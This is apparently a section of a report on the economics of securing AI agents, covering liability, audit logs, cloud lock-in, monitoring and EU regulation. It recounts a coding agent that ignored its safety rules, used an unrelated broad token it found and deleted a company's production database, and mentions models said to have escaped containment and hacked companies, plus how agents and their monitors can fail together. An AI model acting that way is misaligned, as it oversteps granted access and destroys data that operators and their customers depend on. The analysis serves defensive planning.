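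One could argue that the paid log worked, since a single customer's alert exposed the whole operation. That depends on how many customers an attacker targets. Suppose a share s of customers has the log, and a customer with the log notices an intrusion with probability d. If the attacker breaks into n customers independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − sd)^n

If one customer in ten pays for the log and half of those would notice an attack, an attack on 22 organisations has a 68% chance of being discovered, while an attack on one has a 5% chance. If every customer had the log, the chance of discovering an attack on one organisation would rise to 50%. These rates are invented, but they show why relying on a few premium customers works badly when an attacker targets a single company, for example by manipulating the shop's refund agent.

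Microsoft still sells two levels of auditing. In a 2025 comparison of its business plans, it lists the standard level in 11 and the premium level in five. It is unclear whether agent audit logs require an Agent 365 licence. The April FAQ listed them only among the features that come with a cloud subscription. By June, the FAQ also listed them among the features that need an Agent 365 licence, and the August version kept them in both lists.

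The most likely explanation is that every customer gets a basic log and licence holders get more, as with email. Microsoft's documentation gives this some support, describing auditing as automatic for each new agent instance in Agent 365 and the log as covering prompts, responses and the agent's tool use. But it doesn't specify which of these records a customer without the licence would receive.

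A buyer should get the answer in the contract, because Microsoft says the contract overrides the FAQ if the two conflict. The buyer could also test this by having an unlicensed employee's agent open a harmless file, then searching the audit log for a record of the access.

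## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A buyer can test an audit log before signing a contract, but the people an agent harms rarely get to choose its protections. If a shop's agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer suffers most of the damage, while the shop may have saved money by skipping the check that would have caught the mistake. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it.

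### When the party in control doesn't bear the loss

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal in the US, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, but spent it more effectively. Anderson expects problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

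The losses can also fall on strangers. In 2000, attackers used hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 to protect their own computer but not even $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument by Camp and Wolfram, who compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed tradable vulnerability credits, like carbon credits. Varian wanted the operators of the networks that carried the attacks to pay for the damage, since they could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

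A hijacked agent is much like those computers. If an attacker uses the shop's agent to send fraudulent emails to strangers, the strangers bear the losses from the fraud, while the shop pays for some extra tokens.

### How much a company would spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, L the loss from a breach and z the amount spent. One of their formulas, in its simplest form, gives the remaining chance of a breach as

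S(z) = v ÷ (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection each dollar buys. Take v = 10%, L = $1 million and α = 0.0001 per dollar. The first $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, and it takes another $20,000 to halve it again. The company wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, z + S(z) × L. It should stop when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

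z = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α = (√10 − 1) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ $21,600

This lowers the chance of a breach to 3.2%.

Suppose the company bears only a share b of the loss. It then uses bL instead of L in its own calculation, although the total harm is still $1 million.

| Share the company bears | What it spends | Chance of a breach | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $21,600 | 3.2% | $0 |
| 50% | $12,400 | 4.5% | $22,400 |
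| 25% | $5,800 | 6.3% | $47,400 |
| 10% | $0 | 10% | $90,000 |

A company that bears a quarter of the loss from a breach spends about a quarter of the $21,600 it would spend on prevention if it bore the whole loss, and the chance of a breach doubles. The company is about $7,900 better off, but other people's expected losses rise by about $23,700. If it bears a tenth of the loss or less, it spends nothing.

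Even the company that bears the full loss spends only about 22% of its original expected loss of $100,000 on security. Gordon and Loeb concluded that the best amount to spend is generally a small fraction of the expected loss, at most about 37% for the formulas they studied. Some breaches are therefore worth accepting, and an incident alone doesn't prove that a company spent too little.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the formula, and Gordon and Loeb derived their model without using any data, according to Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models* lecture notes. The formula also fixes how much protection a dollar buys, but in Anderson's comparison of banks, the ones that bore the losses got more protection for less money. Making a company liable may therefore lead it to spend more effectively, as well as change how much it spends.

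The same reasoning applies to the shop's choice between levels of protection. The strict level costs an extra $18,262 a month. Because the shop bears the full loss from wrong refunds, it breaks even if the strict level prevents that much in wrong refunds each month. If the errors are leaks of personal data and the shop bears a quarter of the harm, the strict level must prevent about $73,000 of harm a month for the shop to break even.

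### When buyers can't judge quality

Even a buyer who bears the whole loss may choose badly if they can't tell good protection from bad. Anderson illustrates this with a used-car example, based on a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. At that price, no one sells a good car. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000.

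Security products can fail in the same way. Suppose a good monitoring service costs $3,000 a month to provide and is worth $4,000 to a buyer, while a poor one costs $1,000 and is worth $1,500. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and think each equally likely, will pay at most $2,750. The good service can't cover its costs at that price, so it closes, even though buyers would have paid up to $4,000 for it if they could recognise it.

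For agents, hidden quality is a bigger problem for isolation than for checks. The shop can test a model judge on 100 old transcripts with known problems, which would cost about 30 cents at AWS's rates, though collecting the transcripts would also take time. It can't easily find out whether a sandbox provider shares memory between customers or how quickly the provider repairs kernel flaws.

The usual remedy is an outside evaluation, but Anderson warns that it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early US standard for secure computers, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, sellers paid a commercial laboratory, so they could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the results unsatisfactory in every one. A certificate for an agent platform deserves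 similar caution if the platform's owner chose and paid the auditor.

### Who controls what, and who loses

Five parties can lose something when the shop's agent makes a mistake.

| Party | What it controls | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Sandbox, default settings for access and deletion | Customers, if the failure becomes known; damages up to a contractual limit |
| Model developer | The model's behaviour and built-in safeguards | Customers, if the failure becomes known; damages up to a contractual limit |
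| Deploying company | Permissions, approvals, backups, logs | Refunds, lost business, legal claims |
| Customer | Almost nothing | Money, data and time that the company doesn't make good |
| Third party | Nothing | Whatever it can't recover in court |

A cloud provider has a strong interest in isolating its customers from one another. If one AWS customer's agent broke into another's sandbox, every customer would have a reason to leave. AWS has much less to lose if the shop's agent refunds the wrong person, because it earns the same $0.0067 for the session either way. Every session on the metered AgentCore runtime gets its own microVM, whether the customer wants one or not, while authorisation checks and model judges are optional extras. This difference probably reflects both AWS's interests and the fact that all customers need the same isolation but each needs different rules. Providers also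 have less interest in preventing leaks that no one is likely to notice, such as those through side channels.

Model developers are in a similar position. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon would damage Anthropic's reputation, and Anthropic runs a probe on all traffic to catch jailbreaks. An agent that issues an undeserved refund would hardly affect the company.

The standard contracts do little to shift these losses. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it runs there. For an agent, this roughly means AWS is responsible for the microVM and the shop is responsible for what it allows the agent to do. AWS's standard customer agreement has long limited damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have used a similar 12-month limit in their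 standard business terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

At the middle level of protection, the shop pays AWS about $88,000 a year for everything except the model, so that is roughly the most it could recover from AWS. If it bought Claude directly from Anthropic, the most it could recover from Anthropic would be about $78,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $6.2 million with Fable 5.2, although a leaked customer list would do the same harm with either model. A limit tied to fees also falls when prices do. OpenAI's July price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the cost of a year of the reference workload from $816,000 to about $163,000, so the most a customer running that workload could recover from OpenAI would have fallen by four-fifths with no change in the risk.

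These limits bind only the parties to the contract. Anyone else can sue for the full loss but first has to establish who is legally responsible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that the law had no clear answer after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies. US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has since refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed an agent's instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence. For a wrong refund or a leaked address, that would usually be the shop.

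### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, uses Binance's incident report to trace the steps of the theft.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and asked him to download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software did not detect.

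On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers. One belonged to the wallet engineer they had targeted in June, and it held a token that let him deploy software. Nine days later, they used his credentials to run a malicious script, gained access to the service that signs transfers and emptied several of Binance's wallets.

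Binance will bear most of the loss. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has pledged to cover all customer losses and that partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. That leaves about $3.5 billion of the $6.3 billion neither frozen nor intercepted. Customers also temporarily lost access to their money, and Binance only began restoring withdrawals, in phases, on 1 November.

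Anderson's rule doesn't explain this case well at the company level. Binance controlled the systems, had a great deal to lose and had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, yet it left a powerful token on an engineer's computer. It may have underestimated the risk, or no one may have checked which permissions the engineers had.

The rule fits the individual engineer better. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that an employee who suspects an interview was fake has a personal reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, which would cost them almost nothing.

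Other missing controls were also cheap. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine. At E2B's rates, a three-hour coding test on two processors with 4 GiB of memory would cost about 50 cents. A deployment token that expired after an hour would cost nothing extra, although an attacker who controlled the engineer's computer might have waited for the next token.

Requiring a second engineer to approve each deployment costs more. At $15,000 a month per engineer, a three-minute approval costs about $4.50, so 100 deployments a day would cost about $164,000 a year. The requirement would still be worth the money if it lowered the yearly chance of a $6.34 billion theft by one in 38,000. But the attackers controlled several engineers' computers, so the second approval would have to come from a separate device.

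It is harder to say what would have secured the AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The rebuild suggests that the old controls were too loose. If the attackers gained control by having the tool run commands on colleagues' computers, a fixed rule against that could have stopped them at almost no cost. Segal says that the rest of the attack didn't need a model.

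### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents deleted the company's main database. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

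The agent decided to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

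The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The rental companies and their customers had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway, and most had probably never heard of them.

Railway later recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's account of the incident, explains that customers could already undo a deletion made on its website within 48 hours, but deletion commands sent by software took effect at once. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions by software.

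That delay costs very little. AWS charges $0.023 per GB a month for storage, so keeping a terabyte for two extra days costs about $1.50.

Crane and Railway disagree about how far the token's access could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks and that customers had been asking for such limits for years. Railway's Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because a token limited to one project can still delete that project's data.

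PocketOS made mistakes too. It kept no recent backup outside Railway, and it left a working token where an agent could find it. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* blames the company for letting Cursor work without strict supervision, arguing that the tool's dangers were well known. Crane had given the agent written safety rules, but it ignored them. Crane concludes that such rules can't be the only layer of protection.

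This case fits Anderson's rule much better than the Binance theft does. Railway could have prevented the loss for a dollar or two, but PocketOS and its customers suffered the outage. Anderson also suggests why the website had a safeguard that the software interface lacked. Platforms compete for developers, and security that gets in their way makes a platform less attractive. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts relied on Railway carrying out each command immediately.

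### Do lower prices and better defaults help?

Web encryption is a well-known case of security becoming free. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, began issuing free certificates to the public in December 2015, when browsers loaded fewer than 40% of pages over an encrypted connection. By its own figures, the share was about 58% in mid-2017 and 81% in early 2020. The growth also came from Let's Encrypt automating installation and from Google's Chrome browser starting to label unencrypted pages as "not secure", which gave website owners a reason to act.

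The evidence on defaults is more direct. Google turned on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, for more than 150 million people who had not chosen it. In 2022 it reported that attackers were breaking into half as many of these users' accounts as before. Google began with accounts that already had a phone number or other backup method, so the effect might be smaller for other users.

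These cases suggest that a low price isn't enough to get safeguards for agents used. The narrower Railway token was free, but PocketOS still ended up with the broad one because it was the easiest choice when creating a token. AWS's authorisation checks are nearly free too, but they do nothing until a company writes the rules. A provider could help by supplying default rules that block deletions and large payments until the customer changes them.

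Defaults also fail if they annoy people. The Daily WTF notes that coding tools normally ask for approval before each action by an outside service, and users turn this off by adding the service to a trusted list. Two-step verification interrupts a person at sign-in, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times an hour. A 48-hour undo is more likely to stay on because it interrupts no one.

Surveys suggest that many companies adopted agents before they adopted controls. SailPoint, which sells identity security and so benefits from such a result, found in a 2025 survey that 82% of organisations used AI agents but only 44% had policies to secure them. Having a policy also does not mean that an organisation monitors its agents. In Prasakis's small survey of coding-agent users, most did not use a sandbox. Many sandboxes are free, so price can't explain most of the gap between adoption and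 controls.

### What could move the cost back

Reputation clearly influenced Railway, which changed its system within a week of a widely read complaint. But reputation puts pressure on a provider only when people hear about a failure and know whom to blame. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, the recipient has no reason to publicise the mistake, and the customer who was owed the money will probably blame the shop, even if a provider's poor default setting contributed.

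Large buyers can demand protections in their contracts before any harm occurs. If a bank insists on a 48-hour window to undo deletions, the provider may find it simplest to offer the same window to everyone, including small companies like PocketOS that could not have negotiated it. However, Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because that makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

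Insurance can either improve protection or weaken it. If an insurer covers three-quarters of the earlier company's possible $1 million loss for a fixed premium, the company bears only a quarter, so it cuts its spending on protection from $21,600 to $5,800. If the insurer instead requires the full $21,600, its expected payments fall by about $23,700 a year. The requirement costs the company about $7,900, net of the reduction in its own expected loss. Any premium discount between those two amounts would leave both better off. But the insurer has to be able to verify the spending, and with little claims history for agents, it may not know which controls work.

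Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deploying company, which gives it a reason to spend more on safety. But if the company is too small to pay a large claim, the victim goes without compensation, and the company has less reason to prevent a loss larger than its assets.

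The law can also assign the loss directly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation by showing that the product was defective and caused the damage, without having to show that its maker was careless. A contract can't remove that right. If technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove, a court may presume it. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

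The directive would have made little difference to the cases described here. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Someone whose family photographs were destroyed by an agent could have a claim. PocketOS could not claim for its database, because it is a company and the data were for business use. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, which rules out a misdirected refund and probably a morning wasted waiting for a rental car. Recovering those losses still depends on ordinary contract and negligence law, where the limits in the providers' standard terms still matter.

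## What dependence on one provider does to safety tools

A company that can't recover its losses from a provider can at least threaten to leave. That threat is weak if leaving means rebuilding the rules, identities and records that protect its agents. The money, time and risk involved in changing supplier are called switching costs. Higher switching costs let the provider charge more and do less to keep its protections good.

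### Low prices first, higher prices later

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer review the theory in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). In a simple version, several sellers compete to supply a customer for two years. Supplying the customer costs c a year, and changing supplier after the first year costs the customer s. A rival has to charge at least c, so in the second year the current supplier can charge up to

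c + s

before the customer leaves. The sellers can all foresee this profit, so they compete for it in the first year by cutting their price to as little as

c − s

if we ignore interest. If c is $100,000 and s is $30,000, the customer pays $70,000 and then $130,000. The total is $200,000, the same as it would be with no switching cost.

A locked-in customer therefore may not overpay overall if the sellers competed hard at the start. But the sum covers only the price, and a provider can also profit from a committed customer by spending less on quality, which is harder to notice than a price increase. If AWS took a month instead of a week to repair a kernel flaw, the shop's bill would stay the same.

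A seller that charges old and new customers the same price has to choose between profiting from the old ones and attracting new ones. AWS publishes one price list for AgentCore, and companies are adopting agents quickly, so AWS has a reason to keep its list prices low. That reason will weaken once most potential customers have chosen a platform.

Prices so far loosely fit the theory. AWS waives its identity fee for customers who use its runtime or gateway, and AgentCore's processor rate has risen 43% since launch. More expensive hardware could also explain the increase, so the increase is only weak evidence that AWS is exploiting its customers' dependence.

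### What the shop could take with it

Suppose the shop moves its support agent from AWS to another cloud. Several of the technologies it uses are open, which saves some of the work.

Cedar, the language the authorisation rules are written in, is open source, so the shop can run the same rule engine elsewhere. A condition such as "the refund is below $200" can stay unchanged, but the rules refer to tools and the gateway by their AWS names, which the shop has to replace. It also needs a new gateway that sends every tool call to the rule engine and blocks the call if the engine doesn't answer. To test the result, the shop can run a month of recorded calls through both sets of rules and compare the decisions.

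The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. If the order lookup already uses this protocol, a new harness can call it with little new code. The protocol doesn't transfer the agent's credentials or the shop's decisions about who may use each tool.

An agent's identity is probably the hardest part to move to a new provider. It is useful only if the order database, the courier and the payment system accept it, so someone has to set up each of them to accept identities from the new provider. Common sign-in standards such as OAuth make this easier. But providers often don't let customers export the keys behind an identity, since anyone who obtained an exported key could pose as the agent. If the agent acts with individual users' permission, those users may have to grant it again.

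Old traces are easier to move because AWS can record them in OpenTelemetry, an open format. Dashboards, alerts and masking rules usually don't transfer. If the new tool stores refund amounts under a different name, an alert copied from the old tool may never go off, and nobody would know until a large refund went through.

A model judge's instructions are plain text, so the shop can copy them, but it can't take AWS's 13 built-in judges. A different model will score the same sessions differently, so the shop has to reset the score at which a session counts as suspicious. It can do this with old transcripts that people have marked as good or bad. Marking 1,000 of them again would cost $1,500, at three minutes each and $30 an hour, so the shop should keep the marks outside the platform.

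Firecracker, the software behind AWS's microVMs, is open source too. The harness normally comes as a container image that runs on other hosts, although an image built for Arm chips has to be rebuilt for x86. Snapshots are less portable because they depend on the processor and the Firecracker version.

Staff also have to learn the new platform's defaults. An engineer used to AgentCore expects a gateway with Policy attached to block any call that no rule allows. On a platform with the opposite default, that call would go through unless a rule forbade it.

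The days of work in this table are assumptions.

| Protection | What moves | What the shop rebuilds | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Container image, Firecracker | Network limits, session settings | 5 |
| Gateway and rules | Cedar conditions, tools that use the Model Context Protocol | Names in the rules, the gateway itself | 8 |
| Identities | Sign-in standards | Keys, trust with each outside system | 8 |
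| Traces | OpenTelemetry records | Dashboards, alerts, masking | 6 |
| Judges | Instructions, marked transcripts | Built-in judges, score thresholds | 8 |
| Staff | General knowledge | Training, testing the whole system | 10 |

### The transfer fee is the small part

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a provider's network. AWS's standard rate is $0.09 per gigabyte after the first 100 GB each month. With full inputs, the shop's traces come to 314 GB a month, or 3,768 GB a year, so moving a year of them in one go costs

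(3,768 − 100) × $0.09 = $330

The fee would be $77 with AWS's smaller traces. The shop might not have to pay it, because AWS, Microsoft and Google have all offered since 2024 to waive the fee for customers who leave.

The work in the table adds up to 45 days. At $15,000 a month per engineer, that is about $31,200, or 94 times the egress fee. Even if this estimate is five times too high, the engineering would still cost almost 19 times the egress fee.

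Together, the two come to about $31,500. If the shop weighs the cost of moving over two years, it would accept a price increase of about $1,310 a month before leaving for an equally good provider. That is 13% of the $10,200 it pays AWS each month at the strict level, excluding tokens and human approvals. The egress fee accounts for only $14 of the $1,310.

AWS has more room to raise its sandbox prices, though, because E2B would charge more than twice as much unless the shop paused its sandboxes. Switching costs matter more when another provider's price is similar.

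Long commitments can raise the switching cost. At AWS's committed rate, the shop's microVMs cost $5,237 a month. If the shop left AWS with six months of the commitment remaining, it would owe about $31,400 for microVMs it no longer used, which would double the switching cost.

The move also brings risk. If there are 1,000 problem sessions a month, as assumed earlier, a week without a working judge would leave about 230 of them unreviewed. The shop can limit the risk by sending a small share of its traffic to the new platform first. Billing by use helps because the shop pays each provider only for the sessions that provider handles.

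### Built-in tools and independent ones

A company could avoid some of this work by buying its monitoring from an independent vendor that supports several clouds, but cloud providers have good arguments against this.

Cloud and model providers' own safety tools can monitor more than independent tools can. Anthropic's probe reads activations that Anthropic doesn't give its customers, and AWS can observe a sandbox from outside, where the agent can't interfere. An independent tool can use only the data that the provider passes on or the customer's own code records. Built-in tools can also be much cheaper. For example, AWS's logging costs much less than Datadog's agent tracing, although Datadog includes more analysis.

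The best argument for built-in protection may be that a provider can turn it on for every customer, as AWS does with AgentCore's microVMs, whereas customers have to choose, pay for and connect an independent monitor before it protects them.

A company may run agents on AWS, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and on Salesforce. Each platform's own tools may show only part of an incident that crosses all three. An independent tool can put the events in one timeline and apply the same alert to every platform.

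Independence from the provider matters most when the provider may be at fault, because it then holds much of the evidence about its own mistake. In the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service, a customer's alert exposed the intrusion. But the alert used Microsoft's logs, so the customer still depended on Microsoft to record the right events.

An independent vendor that sells threat detection benefits when customers see many threats, and its software needs access to sensitive traces.

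A shop can use the provider's built-in tools to prevent harm and keep its own copy of the evidence elsewhere. Sending 314 GB a month to another company's storage adds about $19 in monthly egress fees to the small cost of an archive. The harness should write this copy itself, because a copy of the provider's log would have the same gaps as the original.

### One identity across several clouds

Microsoft is trying to offer, within its own suite, the view across platforms that an independent tool would give. In November 2026, it extended Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, to 11 other companies' platforms, including Amazon's AgentCore, Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI. Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December. The feature is still in preview, and what it can do varies by platform.

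An administrator connects each platform once. Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into its registry and gives each one an Entra identity, without changing the agents' code. The company can use this identity to set access policies for the agent, assess its risk and revoke its access. On some platforms, Agent 365 also shows what someone asked the agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded.

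This deals with a weakness in separate tools. Suppose the shop's support agent runs on AWS and its developers use an agent from OpenAI. If both agents behave strangely after reading the same malicious document, one administrator can see them in the same list and restrict both. With separate systems, two people might each investigate half of the problem.

Revoking an agent's identity blocks its access only to systems that check that identity. If the support agent opens the order database with a separate key from AWS, that key will keep working after Microsoft revokes the Entra identity. The shop has to find such keys and cancel them too.

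Microsoft has also removed some long-lived keys from the connections between platforms. On supported connections, each platform accepts proof of identity from the other, so there is no stored password to copy or forget to replace. This leaves fewer credentials for an agent to find and misuse, as an agent at PocketOS did, but the change covers only connections to Agent 365.

But the shop now depends on Microsoft as well as on its cloud providers. It can leave AWS more easily, because it could move an agent to Google and keep its Entra policies. Each platform it connects to Entra, however, makes Microsoft harder to replace. The earlier table assumes that replacing the identity system takes eight days for one platform. If each platform took that long, a company with four connected platforms would need 32 days, or about $22,000 of engineering time.

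An attacker who stole the identity supplier's key for signing agents' identities could reach agents on several clouds, unless each platform also ran its own checks. In 2023, attackers used a stolen signing key to get into Microsoft's email service. A careful company would keep a way to stop its most dangerous agents without going through Entra.

### Larger companies buy the independents

Customers who choose an independent security company may not keep one. Larger vendors announced many purchases of AI-security firms in 2025 and early 2026.

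| Announced | Buyer | Company | What it sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of how employees use AI |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters and access controls for AI applications |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Detection of prompt attacks |
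| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Attack testing and filters |
| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Control of software and agents on employees' devices |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Tests for AI applications |

Most of the acquirers are security companies that don't run a large cloud. They have no stake in AWS's or Microsoft's record, and the products they acquired can still cover several platforms. Customers may benefit, because a large vendor can connect the product to tools those customers already use and is less likely to run out of money. The main danger, as with any suite, is that customers may find the product harder to buy alone or replace.

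OpenAI's purchase is different because Promptfoo's software tests applications built on models from both OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI said it would continue the open-source version, which lets outsiders inspect and copy the code. But a company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now gets its testing software from OpenAI.

Google's $32 billion agreement to buy Wiz, also announced in 2025, raises the same issue for clouds. Wiz looks for security weaknesses in customers' accounts at Google, AWS, Microsoft and elsewhere. Google promised to keep Wiz available for rival clouds, but Google will gain if customers start to think those clouds are less safe. A buyer of such a product should ask for the right to export its findings and end the contract if the owner changes.

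### When the agent and its monitor fail together

If an agent and its monitor use the same provider, one fault can affect both, which is not always bad in an outage. Suppose the agent's platform and the monitor are each unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If they always fail together, the agent never runs without its monitor, but if they fail independently, it runs unmonitored for nearly all of the monitor's 43 minutes, or about 1,000 of the shop's million sessions. A separate monitor is safer in an outage only if the harness stops risky actions when the monitor doesn't respond.

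Real outages, however, are usually partial. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated programs at AWS's largest group of data centres, in Northern Virginia, interfered with each other while updating network addresses. This left the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, pointing to no machines. AWS restored the address in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for about 14 hours.

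Virtual machines that were already running mostly kept going. An agent on one of them could have continued to work if it could still reach its model and tools, while a monitor that needed new machines for each batch of transcripts might have stopped. AWS also reported a backlog of events in CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' accounts, so some evidence arrived late. No one appears to have documented harm by an unmonitored agent that night, but in a similar outage an agent could keep running after its monitor stops.

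Buying the monitor from another company doesn't necessarily prevent this, since many security vendors run their products on AWS. The shop should ask which cloud and region its monitor uses, and decide in advance which actions may continue without it.

An attacker is a worse problem than an outage. Someone who takes over the shop's AWS administrator account might switch off the authorisation checks, stop the judge and delete the traces, all from that one account. Keeping the traces in a second AWS account, with different administrators and no permission to delete, would protect them from that attack. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require a second provider, but it wouldn't help against an AWS-wide fault.

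### AWS and Azure become gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets extra duties for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to get this status. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission found that the two companies' proprietary technical features make switching difficult and their large investments in AI services reinforce customers' dependence. Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply.

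Neither service met the law's thresholds of 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, so the Commission relied on other evidence, such as size and switching costs. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (June 2026) says that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when companies choose a cloud. A company that picks a cloud for its models will find that cloud's safety tools, such as its gateway, judges and logs, the easiest to connect.

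The designation covers data and contracts more clearly than it covers an agent's protections. The DMA requires gatekeepers to give business users free and continuous access to data generated through their use of the service, which could include traces. It also forbids gatekeepers from setting unreasonable conditions for ending a contract. Gatekeepers can't force businesses to use their identification service either, but the law defines this as a service that verifies end users or business users, so it is unclear whether the rule covers an agent's identity.

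The law's interoperability rules, which require some platforms to work with competing products, would help more with policies and identities. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said these rules do not yet apply to cloud computing. She said the Commission was checking whether extending them would help customers use several clouds at once.

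That is part of a third, ongoing inquiry, which began in November 2025 alongside the two into AWS and Azure. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026) lists the inquiry's subjects as interoperability barriers, restricted access to data, bundling and unbalanced contract terms. The inquiry could matter more for agent safety than the designations, because a duty to let outside gateways and identity systems connect on equal terms would reduce switching costs other than the egress fee.

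Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, reported the companies' replies to the June findings. AWS argued that the Commission had ignored the range of cloud services available to European customers, and that the DMA would duplicate rules already in the EU's Data Act. Microsoft objected that the Commission was ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud and Gemini models. CISPE (2026), a group of European cloud providers, welcomed the findings but called the omission of Google a structural flaw.

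ICLE, a US research centre, makes the fullest case against designating clouds as gatekeepers in *Clouded Judgment* (2026). It argues that a gatekeeper has to stand between businesses and their customers, while a cloud is an input, like electricity. ICLE also points out that many customers use more than one cloud, that switching costs have fallen and that demand for AI has attracted new competitors.

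The electricity comparison partly holds for plain computing power, which is similar from one supplier to the next. It fits an agent's protections less well, because identities and policies differ between platforms. A customer that uses two clouds can't necessarily move between them, either. A company might run its support agent on AWS and its office software on Azure for years without being able to transfer either one cheaply.

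### The end of switching charges

The EU's Data Act applies to cloud providers of every size, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges. The ban covers fees for moving data to another provider or to the customer's own machines (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Before the ban starts, providers may recover costs directly linked to the switch. Afterwards, customers will still pay for ordinary services and for their own migration work.

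The ban is worth at most $330 for the shop's traces, or about 1% of the estimated cost of leaving. It would matter far more to a company with petabytes of video.

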